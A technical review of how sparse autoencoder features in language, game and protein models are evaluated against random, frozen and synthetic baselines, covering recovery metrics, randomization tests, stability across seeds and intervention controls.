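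Noël also found that such comparisons depend heavily on details that papers rarely report. Researchers usually remove a latent at the token where it fires most strongly, but that token often differs between SAEs. Among six SAEs that started from the same weights, including two with soft-frozen decoders, the token was the same in any two SAEs for only 13.9% of latents on average. Measuring every SAE at the same tokens removed nearly all of the differences between SAEs in how much each latent mattered.

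The size of the removed activation also matters. Noël compared a trained SAE's rarest latents with equally rare ones from a random dictionary and found that the trained latents had less effect on the model's predictions. When Noël divided each effect by the size of the change to the activations, the trained latents had more effect. Both differences were statistically significant, so whether a study finds that a trained SAE beats a random one can depend on whether it makes this adjustment.

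## Tests where the right features are known

A description score can't measure recovery, meaning how many of the true features a dictionary contains, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers can get a list of true features in other systems by building artificial activations from features they choose, or by training a network on board games, where the moves determine what is on every square. Biologists have labelled many of the functional parts of proteins, which provides a partial list.

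### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Alongside their frozen SAEs on language models, Korznikov and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, which varies moderately around 1. About 20 features are present in each data point. Most earlier synthetic tests had roughly twice as many features as dimensions. The ratio here is 32, the same as the expansion factor of the team's SAEs on Gemma.

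They trained four SAE designs on these data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Both numbers matched the truth, whereas anyone training an SAE on a language model has to guess them. To test recovery, they found the decoder direction with the highest cosine to each true feature and counted a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The nearest of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.34, so matches by luck are not a concern.

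In the first version of the data, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, and the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three designs had an explained variance of about 0.67, which many people would take as a sign of a reasonable SAE.

In the second version, the probability of a feature being present ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This is closer to real models, where some latents fire constantly and most rarely do. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four had an explained variance of about 0.71, so explained variance did not reflect how many features each design recovered.

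The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. With these probabilities, the most common 43% of features account for nearly 99% of all firings, so missing the others added very little to TopK's reconstruction error. The most common 8% account for only about 55% of firings. Because the three weaker designs still tied with TopK on explained variance, they must have reconstructed much of the rest from directions that match no single feature.

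The main result in the first version of the paper was that SAEs recover 9% of the true features. The current version gives 7% to 9% for three of the four designs and treats TopK as an exception. The original figure could be read as a limit on SAEs in general, but TopK's result shows that an SAE can find these directions.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because it allows exactly 20 active latents on every data point, which leaves training less room for alternative solutions. They also call its advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma's activations the frozen versions of a TopK SAE score close to the fully trained one, as they do for other designs. This is weak evidence, because they themselves argue that the scores used on Gemma can't show whether an SAE has found the right features. TopK may still recover more of Gemma's features than BatchTopK does.

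TopK's success may also depend on setting the sparsity correctly. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes another test with known features that used a stricter match cutoff of 0.9. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 latents at a time, but only 24.2% with 30 and 23.4% with 50.

### SynthSAEBench

The features in that experiment occur independently of one another, which is unrealistic because, for example, a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger synthetic benchmark that includes such relations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a child feature can be present only if its parent is, and siblings are never present together. The features are also weakly correlated,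 and their frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do.

The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has latents. They score recovery in two ways. The first pairs every latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that make the cosines as high as possible, and averages those cosines. The second treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and computes the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

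$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a latent fires on 10 data points, and its feature is present on 16 data points, including 8 of those 10. The latent's precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62.

The best SAE design, Matryoshka, peaked at an F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can extract.

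Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose while their recovery fell, because the SAEs were reducing their error by using accidental overlaps between features.

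Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs are based on the assumption that features are linear directions, which is true by construction in the benchmark, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data would only make their task harder.

This reasoning works only if the synthetic task isn't harder than the real one in some other way, and crowding could make it harder. If features point in random directions and have equal strength, interference will sometimes make an absent feature register as strongly as a present one. The table gives a rough estimate of how many absent features do this on a typical data point. This estimate appears in neither paper. The Gemma row assumes that each of the 73,728 latents in Korznikov and colleagues' SAE stands for a real feature.

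| Data | Dimensions | Features | Present at once | Absent features that look present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | about 40 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | fewer than 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, assumed | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | about 5 |

The 100-dimensional data are far more crowded than Gemma's activations would be on this assumption, so failure on them does not give a lower bound for Gemma. SynthSAEBench has hardly any crowding. SAEs fail on it for other reasons, such as family trees of features and too small a dictionary, which plausibly apply to real models too. The lower-bound argument is therefore more convincing for SynthSAEBench, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or amount of correlation for synthetic data.

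Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), the average cosine between each true feature and its nearest latent.

| SAE design | Explained variance, 20 active | MMCS, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | MMCS, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
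| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK again performs best. Unlike in the 100-dimensional data, explained variance ranks the designs in almost the same order as recovery does. Explained variance is therefore a misleading measure of how much an SAE has recovered, but it can still show which SAE has recovered more.

Matryoshka ranks last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own results. They pair latents with features one to one and use a modified Matryoshka training loss, and either could explain the difference. The dictionary size is also unclear. An SAE with the 3,200 latents of the first experiment could not average 0.825 over 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, so either the dictionary was larger or the average covers only some of the features. I would not put much weight on the ranking until someone repeats both measurements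 on the same SAEs.

Synthetic data can't check every kind of score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* explains that an artificial feature has no meaning for a language model to describe, and that there is no network in which to edit a fact. Synthetic data therefore can't check description scores, the measure on which random transformers did best.

### Chess and Othello

Board games are a middle case between synthetic data and ordinary text, because the network is a real trained transformer but people can state exactly what it ought to represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two eight-layer transformers with 512 dimensions, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games.

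The chess and Othello networks are given only lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". To predict legal moves, they have to track the board, and the chess network's predictions are legal 99.8% of the time. Earlier research found that linear classifiers can read the board from both networks' activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven different language models trained on Othello moves all learn the board layout.

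Karvonen and colleagues define a board-state property as a yes-or-no question about the position, such as whether there is a knight on f3. Chess has 768 such properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128 (two colours of disc on 64 squares). For chess they add strategic properties, such as whether the player is in check or can attack two major pieces at once (a fork).

They trained over 500 SAEs per game on the activations after the sixth layer and scored them with two measures. The first, coverage, asks whether each property has a latent of its own. Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be the detector that says yes when latent $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum activation. For a set of properties $G$,

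$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

The second metric, board reconstruction, scores latents together. In 1,000 games, the team finds every latent that is at least 95% precise for some property. In 1,000 other games, it predicts that a property holds whenever any latent found for that property fires, then computes the F1 score of the whole predicted board. A latent that fires only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 misses most positions with a white knight on f3, so it scores badly on coverage, but it helps with reconstruction.

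The baseline consists of SAEs trained on the same architecture with random weights. The table shows the best scores for pieces on squares.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifier, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

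The gap between the trained and random networks is much larger here than on description scores in large Pythia models, where the two tie. A more detailed table in the same paper lists lower figures for the trained chess SAE, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but the gap is still very large. The trained SAEs also fall well short of the linear classifiers on coverage, so they don't isolate everything the network represents.

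The result depends on Karvonen and colleagues' sensible choice not to count chess pieces that are still on their starting squares. With that rule, an SAE on the first layer of the trained chess network, where there is little board information, scores 0.01 on reconstruction, compared with 0.52 when those pieces are counted. Most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so you can guess much of the board from how far into the game a token is.

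### Protein annotations

Biological databases also provide known features for testing protein models. Simon and Zou used one in their comparison, where shuffling ESM-2's weights cut the number of latents matching known features from as many as 2,548 per layer to none. How much this result means depends on what they counted as a match.

Simon and Zou used 50,000 proteins from the expert-reviewed database Swiss-Prot. A latent may fire on only one or two amino acids in a region hundreds long, so recall per amino acid would be close to zero even for a perfect detector. For example, one latent fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes. It never fired outside the annotated regions in the 45 test proteins, but its recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore count a region as found if the latent fires anywhere in it, which raises this latent's recall to 1. They still calculate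 precision per amino acid.

A match requires an F1 above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half. This standard is lenient, since a latent that finds every region passes with a precision of just over one third. This makes some of the 2,548 matches less impressive, but it makes the shuffled network's lack of any matches more impressive. Simon and Zou tried 6 training settings per layer for the shuffled network and 20 for the trained one, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of thousands of matches.

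They also compared the SAE with single neurons, of which at most 46 per layer matched a concept. Raw counts overstate the difference because the SAE has 10,240 latents and each layer has only 320 neurons. At best, about 25% of latents and 14% of neurons matched a concept. The number of different concepts found, up to 143 for the SAE and 15 for the neurons, is better evidence that the SAE adds something, although a larger dictionary also increases that number.

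Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 of the trained network's latents and then predict from the descriptions how strongly each latent would fire on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. But how well a description predicted a latent's activity was almost unrelated to how well the latent matched an annotation (r = 0.11). Simon and Zou see this as good news, because descriptions also work for latents that the database doesn't cover. It also means that a good description is very little evidence that a latent matches a known concept.

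A latent that matches no known feature may still be good, though, because the labels are incomplete. One latent fires on a particular position in a pattern called the Nudix box. It also fired strongly on a protein that Swiss-Prot doesn't label as having this pattern, and another database confirmed that the protein contains it.

### Why random networks fail these tests

Heap and colleagues suggest why random weights ruined the chess result but not their own scores on Pythia. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own word, so the sparse structure of the text already matches meaning. In a board game, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, and nothing in the input corresponds to it in the same way.

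*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives some support for the point about rarity. It reports that dictionaries for an Othello network need far more active features than those for language models. In some late layers, the average number of active features was close to 128, the number of dimensions in that network.

Karvonen and colleagues' F1 scores for individual chess properties allow a more detailed check of the explanation. Each score is for either the best SAE latent or a linear classifier.

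| Property | Classifier, trained | Classifier, random | Best latent, trained | Best latent, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Player could give check next move | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
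| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The random network does well on the queen and castling. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such properties correlate with the move number or with simple patterns in the text, such as the "0-0" that records castling. A high F1 score is also easier to get on common properties. A latent that fires on every position scores 0.93 if the player has a queen in 87% of positions, and 0.52 if a checking move is available in 35%. Some of the random network's best scores may therefore require no information about the game.

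Rarity alone doesn't explain this pattern. Legal en passant captures are rare, and the random network has no useful latent for them, but all the failures are cases where the network must combine several moves to get the answer. The second half of Heap and colleagues' explanation, about alignment with the input, therefore explains more of the pattern.

The two studies also used different tests. Heap and colleagues checked whether any description fits a latent, while Karvonen and colleagues checked whether a latent matches a property on a list they had drawn up beforehand. Even the trained networks in the second study had many latents that respond only to surface details such as particular tokens, and a random chess network probably has plenty that would earn a good description like "the letter N". In the shuffled protein network, for example, the latents for single amino acids would be easy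 to describe but match no biological concept. Part of the contrast between games and language therefore comes from the test, and running a description score on the random chess network would measure how much.

The choice of token also mattered in the chess test. The team always measured activations at the full stop before White's move, so the current token was the same every time. A random transformer mostly preserves the identity of the current token, which is no help here. Its activations otherwise contain only the position in the text and a faint, jumbled trace of the earlier moves.

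The moves determine the board completely, so in principle everything in the table can be worked out from the input. But a random network fails when the answer isn't available from the current token, its position or a rough count of what came before. The classifier on the random network scored 0.00 for check, even though the plus sign that marks the check in "Qxd1+ 6." is only three characters before the full stop.

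A comparable test for language would need labels for properties that depend on context, measured at tokens that don't reveal the label by themselves. Karvonen and colleagues consider it a significant challenge to build such objective measures for natural language, because nobody can list in advance what a language model should represent the way one can list the squares of a chessboard.

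## What each baseline implies for claims of discovery

Most claims about a language model's features rest on a comparison with a control. The right control depends on the claim, and "the SAE discovered this feature" can mean several things.

### Four claims about one latent

Take Heap and colleagues' latent for the beginnings of famous surnames in the trained Pythia-6.9B. A researcher who calls this a discovery could mean any of these:

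- The text contains the pattern. Famous surnames turn up in web text in settings that set them apart from other words.
- The activations carry the pattern. Someone who had only the activations could pick these tokens out.
- Training put the pattern there. An untrained Pythia reading the same text wouldn't have it.
- The network uses the pattern. Changing the latent changes the network's predictions in a way that fits the description.

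| Claim | Control that could refute it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains the pattern | Fresh text, shuffled labels, and methods that read the text directly | People or a language model label new text for the pattern, and the labels behave as claimed |
| The activations carry it | Shuffled labels, or a network that gets a fresh random vector for every token | A latent or a simple classifier picks out the pattern on new text |
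| Training put it there | Randomized transformers and early training checkpoints | The pattern is missing or much weaker in untrained networks that go through the same analysis |
| The network uses it | The same intervention on random latents of similar strength | Changing the latent does more than changing the random ones |

The table omits random directions, PCA, ICA and frozen SAEs because they mainly test the method. If ICA also finds a direction for famous surnames, all four claims can still be true. That result would show only that finding the pattern didn't require an SAE.

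Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others. For example, Bricken and colleagues showed that their model used its Arabic latent, but an SAE could plausibly find such a latent in an untrained network too.

### Claims about a dataset

Some researchers use SAEs to study a collection of texts rather than what the network has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, HypotheSAEs. It trains an SAE on embeddings, the vectors that a language model produces for whole texts. It then selects the latents that best predict some outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests get more clicks".

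When researchers use an SAE to find hypotheses about a body of text, the right baseline is a method that works directly on the text, such as a word count. A hypothesis about protests would be just as true if it came from an SAE on a randomized network, but the SAE would be unnecessary if a simple word count led to the same hypothesis.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines for HypotheSAEs: topic models, counts of words and short phrases, prompting a language model for hypotheses, and selecting directly from the embedding's own dimensions without an SAE. HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of them, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. On synthetic datasets with known correct hypotheses, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports a gain of at least 0.06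 in F1. None of the listed baselines uses a frozen or random SAE, so the comparison shows that the SAE step helps but not how much of the improvement comes from training the SAE.

These claims are also easier to check than claims about a network. Once the hypothesis is in words, a person or a language model can label which headlines are about protests and test whether the labels predict clicks. Peng and colleagues point out that the activations are then no longer needed, so it matters little if the latent misses half of the protest headlines.

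Checking the labels doesn't remove confounding. A phrase might predict a speaker's party only because one party gave more speeches in certain years. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this at the selection step, where the statistical model can account for such background variables.

The same approach works on text that language models write. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the responses of different chatbots, and one of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 politely asks the user for more context. Anyone can test this by counting such requests in new responses.

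If the concept is known beforehand, the relevant baseline is a classifier on the raw activations. Peng and colleagues describe a study with 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing the names of basketball players, in which a classifier on SAE latents did no better than this baseline. They argue that this is to be expected, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, and that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified. The argument relies partly on a method that Movva and Peng, who lead the paper, developed themselves.

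### Testing a network against randomized copies

Showing that a feature tracks the input text isn't enough to support a claim about what a network learned, because that claim is about what the weights add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing such claims statistically. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

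The proposed test runs the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomized copies. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If four of 100 randomized copies score at least as high as the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 5/101, or about 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to linear classifiers on network activations, with 100 randomized copies each time. In predicting whether a film review was positive, classifiers on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the randomized copies. In labeling parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers beat the copies.

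In a third experiment, the classifiers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The randomized copies kept the trained embeddings, which explained about 45% of the variance in location on their own and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained network's final layers were clearly better than the random ones, but most of the geographic information the classifiers could recover was already in the embeddings. Those embeddings came from training, so the experiment shows that the later layers add little, not that the geography is unlearned.

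When a feature fails the untrained-network test, the activations can still carry the information, but training may not be responsible for it. For example, much of what identifies a part of speech is in the word itself and survives random layers.

With $B$ randomized copies, the smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such controls as requiring little compute, which is true for many methods, but an SAE has to be retrained on each copy. For Pythia-6.9B, at about 70 GPU hours each, 19 copies would take about 1,330 GPU hours. Heap and colleagues needed far fewer because they argued that a high score doesn't require training, and a single random network that matches the trained one is enough to show this. Showing that a trained network beats random networks in general takes many of them.

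Randomly rotating the activations is a good test of claims about single neurons, and Bau and colleagues used it for that, but it gives no information about an SAE. An SAE trained on rotated activations can rotate its own directions to match and reach the same loss.

Sometimes a pattern makes a randomized control almost unnecessary. Peng and colleagues describe an Anthropic study of a language model writing a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Right after that line, the model had active latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that ended the next line. "Rabbit" hadn't appeared yet, so its latent couldn't just be detecting the current word. The researchers then confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme by intervening on it.

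### Two calculations about chance

Suppose 85 of 100 latents from a trained network have descriptions that pass some threshold, compared with 70 of 100 from a randomized network. The gap is 15 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.058$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated gap, so it runs from about 4 to 26 points. The trained network probably has a lead, but it could be small or large. Narrowing the margin to 5 points on either side would take about 520 latents per network. Even then, the interval would account only for the random choice of latents, and a different random network or SAE seed could also change the gap.

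When judging a single latent, the random network's 70% rate matters more than the gap between the two networks. A latent from the trained network is only 85/70, or about 1.2, times as likely to be describable as one from the random network. A good description therefore raises an even chance that the latent came from the trained network to about 55%.

The other calculation concerns searching a large dictionary. Researchers often look for the latent that correlates best with some label. Suppose every latent is pure noise. Over $n$ examples, the correlation between a noise latent and the label has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the largest of $m$ such correlations is around

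$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 73{,}728}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.15$$

for the dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues used on Gemma and 1,000 examples. (The formula runs slightly high, and the average is closer to 0.14.) Taken alone, a correlation of 0.15 over 1,000 examples would have a p-value of about two in a million. As the best of 73,728, it's what one should expect from noise. With only 100 examples, the winner would reach about 0.4.

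Sparse noise latents can reach even higher correlations by chance. Suppose a label applies to 10 of the 1,000 examples and a noise latent fires on one example. There is a 1% chance that this example has the label, in which case the correlation is 0.31. In a dictionary of 73,728 such latents, we would expect over 700 to reach that correlation.

The standard remedy for chance matches is to choose the latent on one set of examples and measure its correlation with the concept on another, where the correlation of a noise latent falls to about zero. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate sparse probing scores, because some of tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. Held-out examples don't remove this effect, because their frozen encoder's latents are random directions in a trained network's activations, and a direction that happens to correlate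 with a concept will still do so on new text. Only a control dictionary of the same size, put through the same search, can show how much these matches contribute to the score.

### Latents that recur across seeds

An SAE's random initialization can also produce a latent that looks like a discovery. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same Pythia-160M activations, in the same order, with different seeds. They paired the latents one to one to maximize cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

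Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and the older ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs.

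A latent with a good description may not recur in another SAE. One latent in the Pythia experiment was described as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with it and fired on fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and should not be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

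Agreement between two dictionaries depends heavily on how much data the SAEs were trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction scores were close to the reference much earlier, and in several settings SAEs trained on less data had higher description scores. A team that stops training when the benchmarks level off may therefore be labelling latents that would change with more data.

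Agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds also needs a random baseline. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with any given direction, so an average similarity of 0.14 between two dictionaries means no more agreement than chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, presented at ICML 2026, reports every similarity score against a random dictionary. In its runs with limited compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in the latents' firing patterns and effects lagged behind.

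An SAE can also outperform a baseline. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes an SAE for a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die. Between seeds, 77% of matched latents agreed on at least two of the three variables that characterize each latent's decoder, compared with 1.2% for a random choice from the same candidates.

The random baseline matters most for average similarities. With a cutoff of 0.7, unrelated directions practically never match, so chance doesn't explain the 42% match rate on Pythia-160M. Comparison with a random dictionary also can't show whether SAEs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs used the same seed, so similar latents in neighbouring layers may partly reflect their shared initialization.

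A stable latent, one that recurs across seeds, probably responds to something in the activations. Unstable latents are harder to judge, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that they span much the same subspace in every SAE. Their results suggest that filtering for stability is practical. They pooled latents from several SAEs, started a new SAE from those most likely to recur, and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. GPT-5 could also predict from a description alone whether a latent was stable, with an accuracy of 0.88, probably because unstable latents so often respond to fragments of words.

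### Matched-random latents

A feature's recurrence does not show that the network uses it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, another ICML 2026 paper, distinguishes recurrence from use in a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by option prices. The data are quotes from 45 trading sessions for options on SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. This setting is useful because the relevant quantities are known in advance.

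A standard SAE analysis found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds: moneyness (how far an option's strike price is from the current price), the level of the fund, interest rates, and the earlier skew and curvature of the volatility curve. Linear classifiers could also predict several such quantities from the latents, explaining 27% to 49% of their variance on new data.

The study then changed the latents in the running network and compared each one's effect with that of changing random other latents. Of the five families, only moneyness had a larger effect than random latents, at 4.49 times its baseline. Moneyness and earlier skew also had a significant joint effect (p = 0.030 against 300 random pairs), so the network seems to use skew in combination with moneyness.

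The five families had already passed the checks most SAE papers rely on. Without the random latents for comparison, any nonzero effect would have looked like evidence that the model uses those families, because changing almost any latent changes the output a little.

The choice of random latents matters because removing a latent that fires strongly usually has a bigger effect, and Noël's comparison of rare latents gave the opposite result after adjustment for the size of the change. It makes sense to match the random latents for strength and firing rate, and to report the result with and without that adjustment.

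Failing this test isn't conclusive either, because networks can have backup routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ that is 0 or 1 goes to two units, $A$ and $B$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When $X$ is 1, setting $A$ to 0 changes nothing, because $B$ is enough. An experimenter who only tried this would conclude that the network ignores $A$. But setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output, which shows that the output can depend on $A$. Large networks may have many such routes, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

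### Scores that need no description

A low description score may mean that the latent has no pattern or that the language model described it badly. The second seems to have happened with the Pythia latent for Procter & Gamble, which got a vague description about word fragments. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving out the description. It counts a latent as interpretable if someone who has seen examples where it fires can tell such examples from ones where it doesn't.

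In the intruder test, a person or a language model sees five snippets with some tokens highlighted. The latent fires in four of them, and the task is to find the fifth. Guessing is right 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves and were right 64% of the time over 105 latents, and 78% when the snippets came from the latent's strongest activations. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The language model's scores were mostly lower than the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two. The language model had 50 trials per latent, so a score above about 31% is unlikely to come from guessing.

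They also propose a score that takes less compute, using a small embedding model to turn each snippet into a vector. The score is an AUROC that measures how well the vectors of snippets where the feature fires cluster together and away from the rest.

Both tests remove the explainer's mistakes from comparisons between dictionaries. In a comparison between trained and random networks, those mistakes include the vague descriptions that may lower the scores of the trained network's late layers. But a detector for a single word would pass the intruder test easily, since the same word would be highlighted in all four firing snippets, so the random networks would probably still score well. This is a guess, because Paulo and Belrose tested latents only from trained models.

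### The frozen-baseline checklist

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen variants, scoring them on the metrics behind the claim, using several seeds, and interpreting each gap separately. They also recommend drawing the random directions using the covariance of the activations for the frozen decoder and uniformly for the other two. These steps take little compute compared with randomizing the network and would expose many weak claims.

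Every baseline in the checklist uses the trained network, so the checklist can't show that training produced a feature. It also omits interventions on matched random latents and doesn't specify how many seeds or how large a gap would be convincing. With three random baselines, the p-value from the randomization test can't fall below 0.25. The study's t-tests get smaller p-values from three seeds only by assuming normally distributed scores. The study's description scores come from a single run, so they don't follow the checklist's advice on seeds.

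Flaws in the metrics also affect the comparison. If word detectors score well on a metric, a trained SAE could beat all three baselines by having more word detectors. Reporting token distribution entropy or effective receptive field alongside the scores would reveal this. The checklist compares whole dictionaries, so a new SAE can pass even if half of its latents are no better than the baselines'. Korznikov and colleagues note that the baselines should also work for transcoders, which predict one layer's output from its input, but they haven't run that experiment.

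### Three readings of the evidence

Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both blame the metrics. Heap et al. call the common SAE metrics "useful but insufficient proxies", and Korznikov et al. argue that passing the benchmarks may be necessary but isn't sufficient. Neither group says that SAE features are fake. Blaming the metrics is the best supported reading, because a few good examples are enough to show that a test can't tell two things apart, and both groups provide them.

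Another reading is that the features are real but mostly describe the input. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023 when their shuffled network produced many latents for single tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) formalizes this reading by deriving the SAE's training objective from a topic model, which treats each document as a weighted mixture of topics. Each latent corresponds to a topic, and its activation to the topic's weight. People have long used topic models to summarize collections of text without claiming to learn anything about a neural network. SAE features may still tell us something about the network, since the SAE reads activations that depend on training, but the derivation explains why the same tool works for headlines and for language models. Peng and colleagues effectively turn this reading into a recommendation,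 since someone studying headlines wants a dictionary that describes the input.

In a third group of results, trained SAEs and trained networks measurably outperform their baselines. Noël's trained latents affected the model's predictions about twice as much as those of an untrained SAE. Karvonen and colleagues' chess network did far better than its random copy, and in Korznikov and colleagues' own tables, the fully trained SAE has higher explained variance in every comparison. These advantages appear mostly on tests that depend on the decoder, on context, or on what the network does with a feature.

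All three can be true together, since they concern the metrics, the typical latent and the average difference between dictionaries. The disagreement is over how many latents in a given dictionary represent more than the input. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, only the trained network had latents that fired on many different words and still had accurate descriptions, and these were a minority of the small printed sample. Researchers interested in such latents can reasonably keep using SAEs, but anyone who needs every label to be accurate can't rely on the average score and has to test the latents that matter one at a time.
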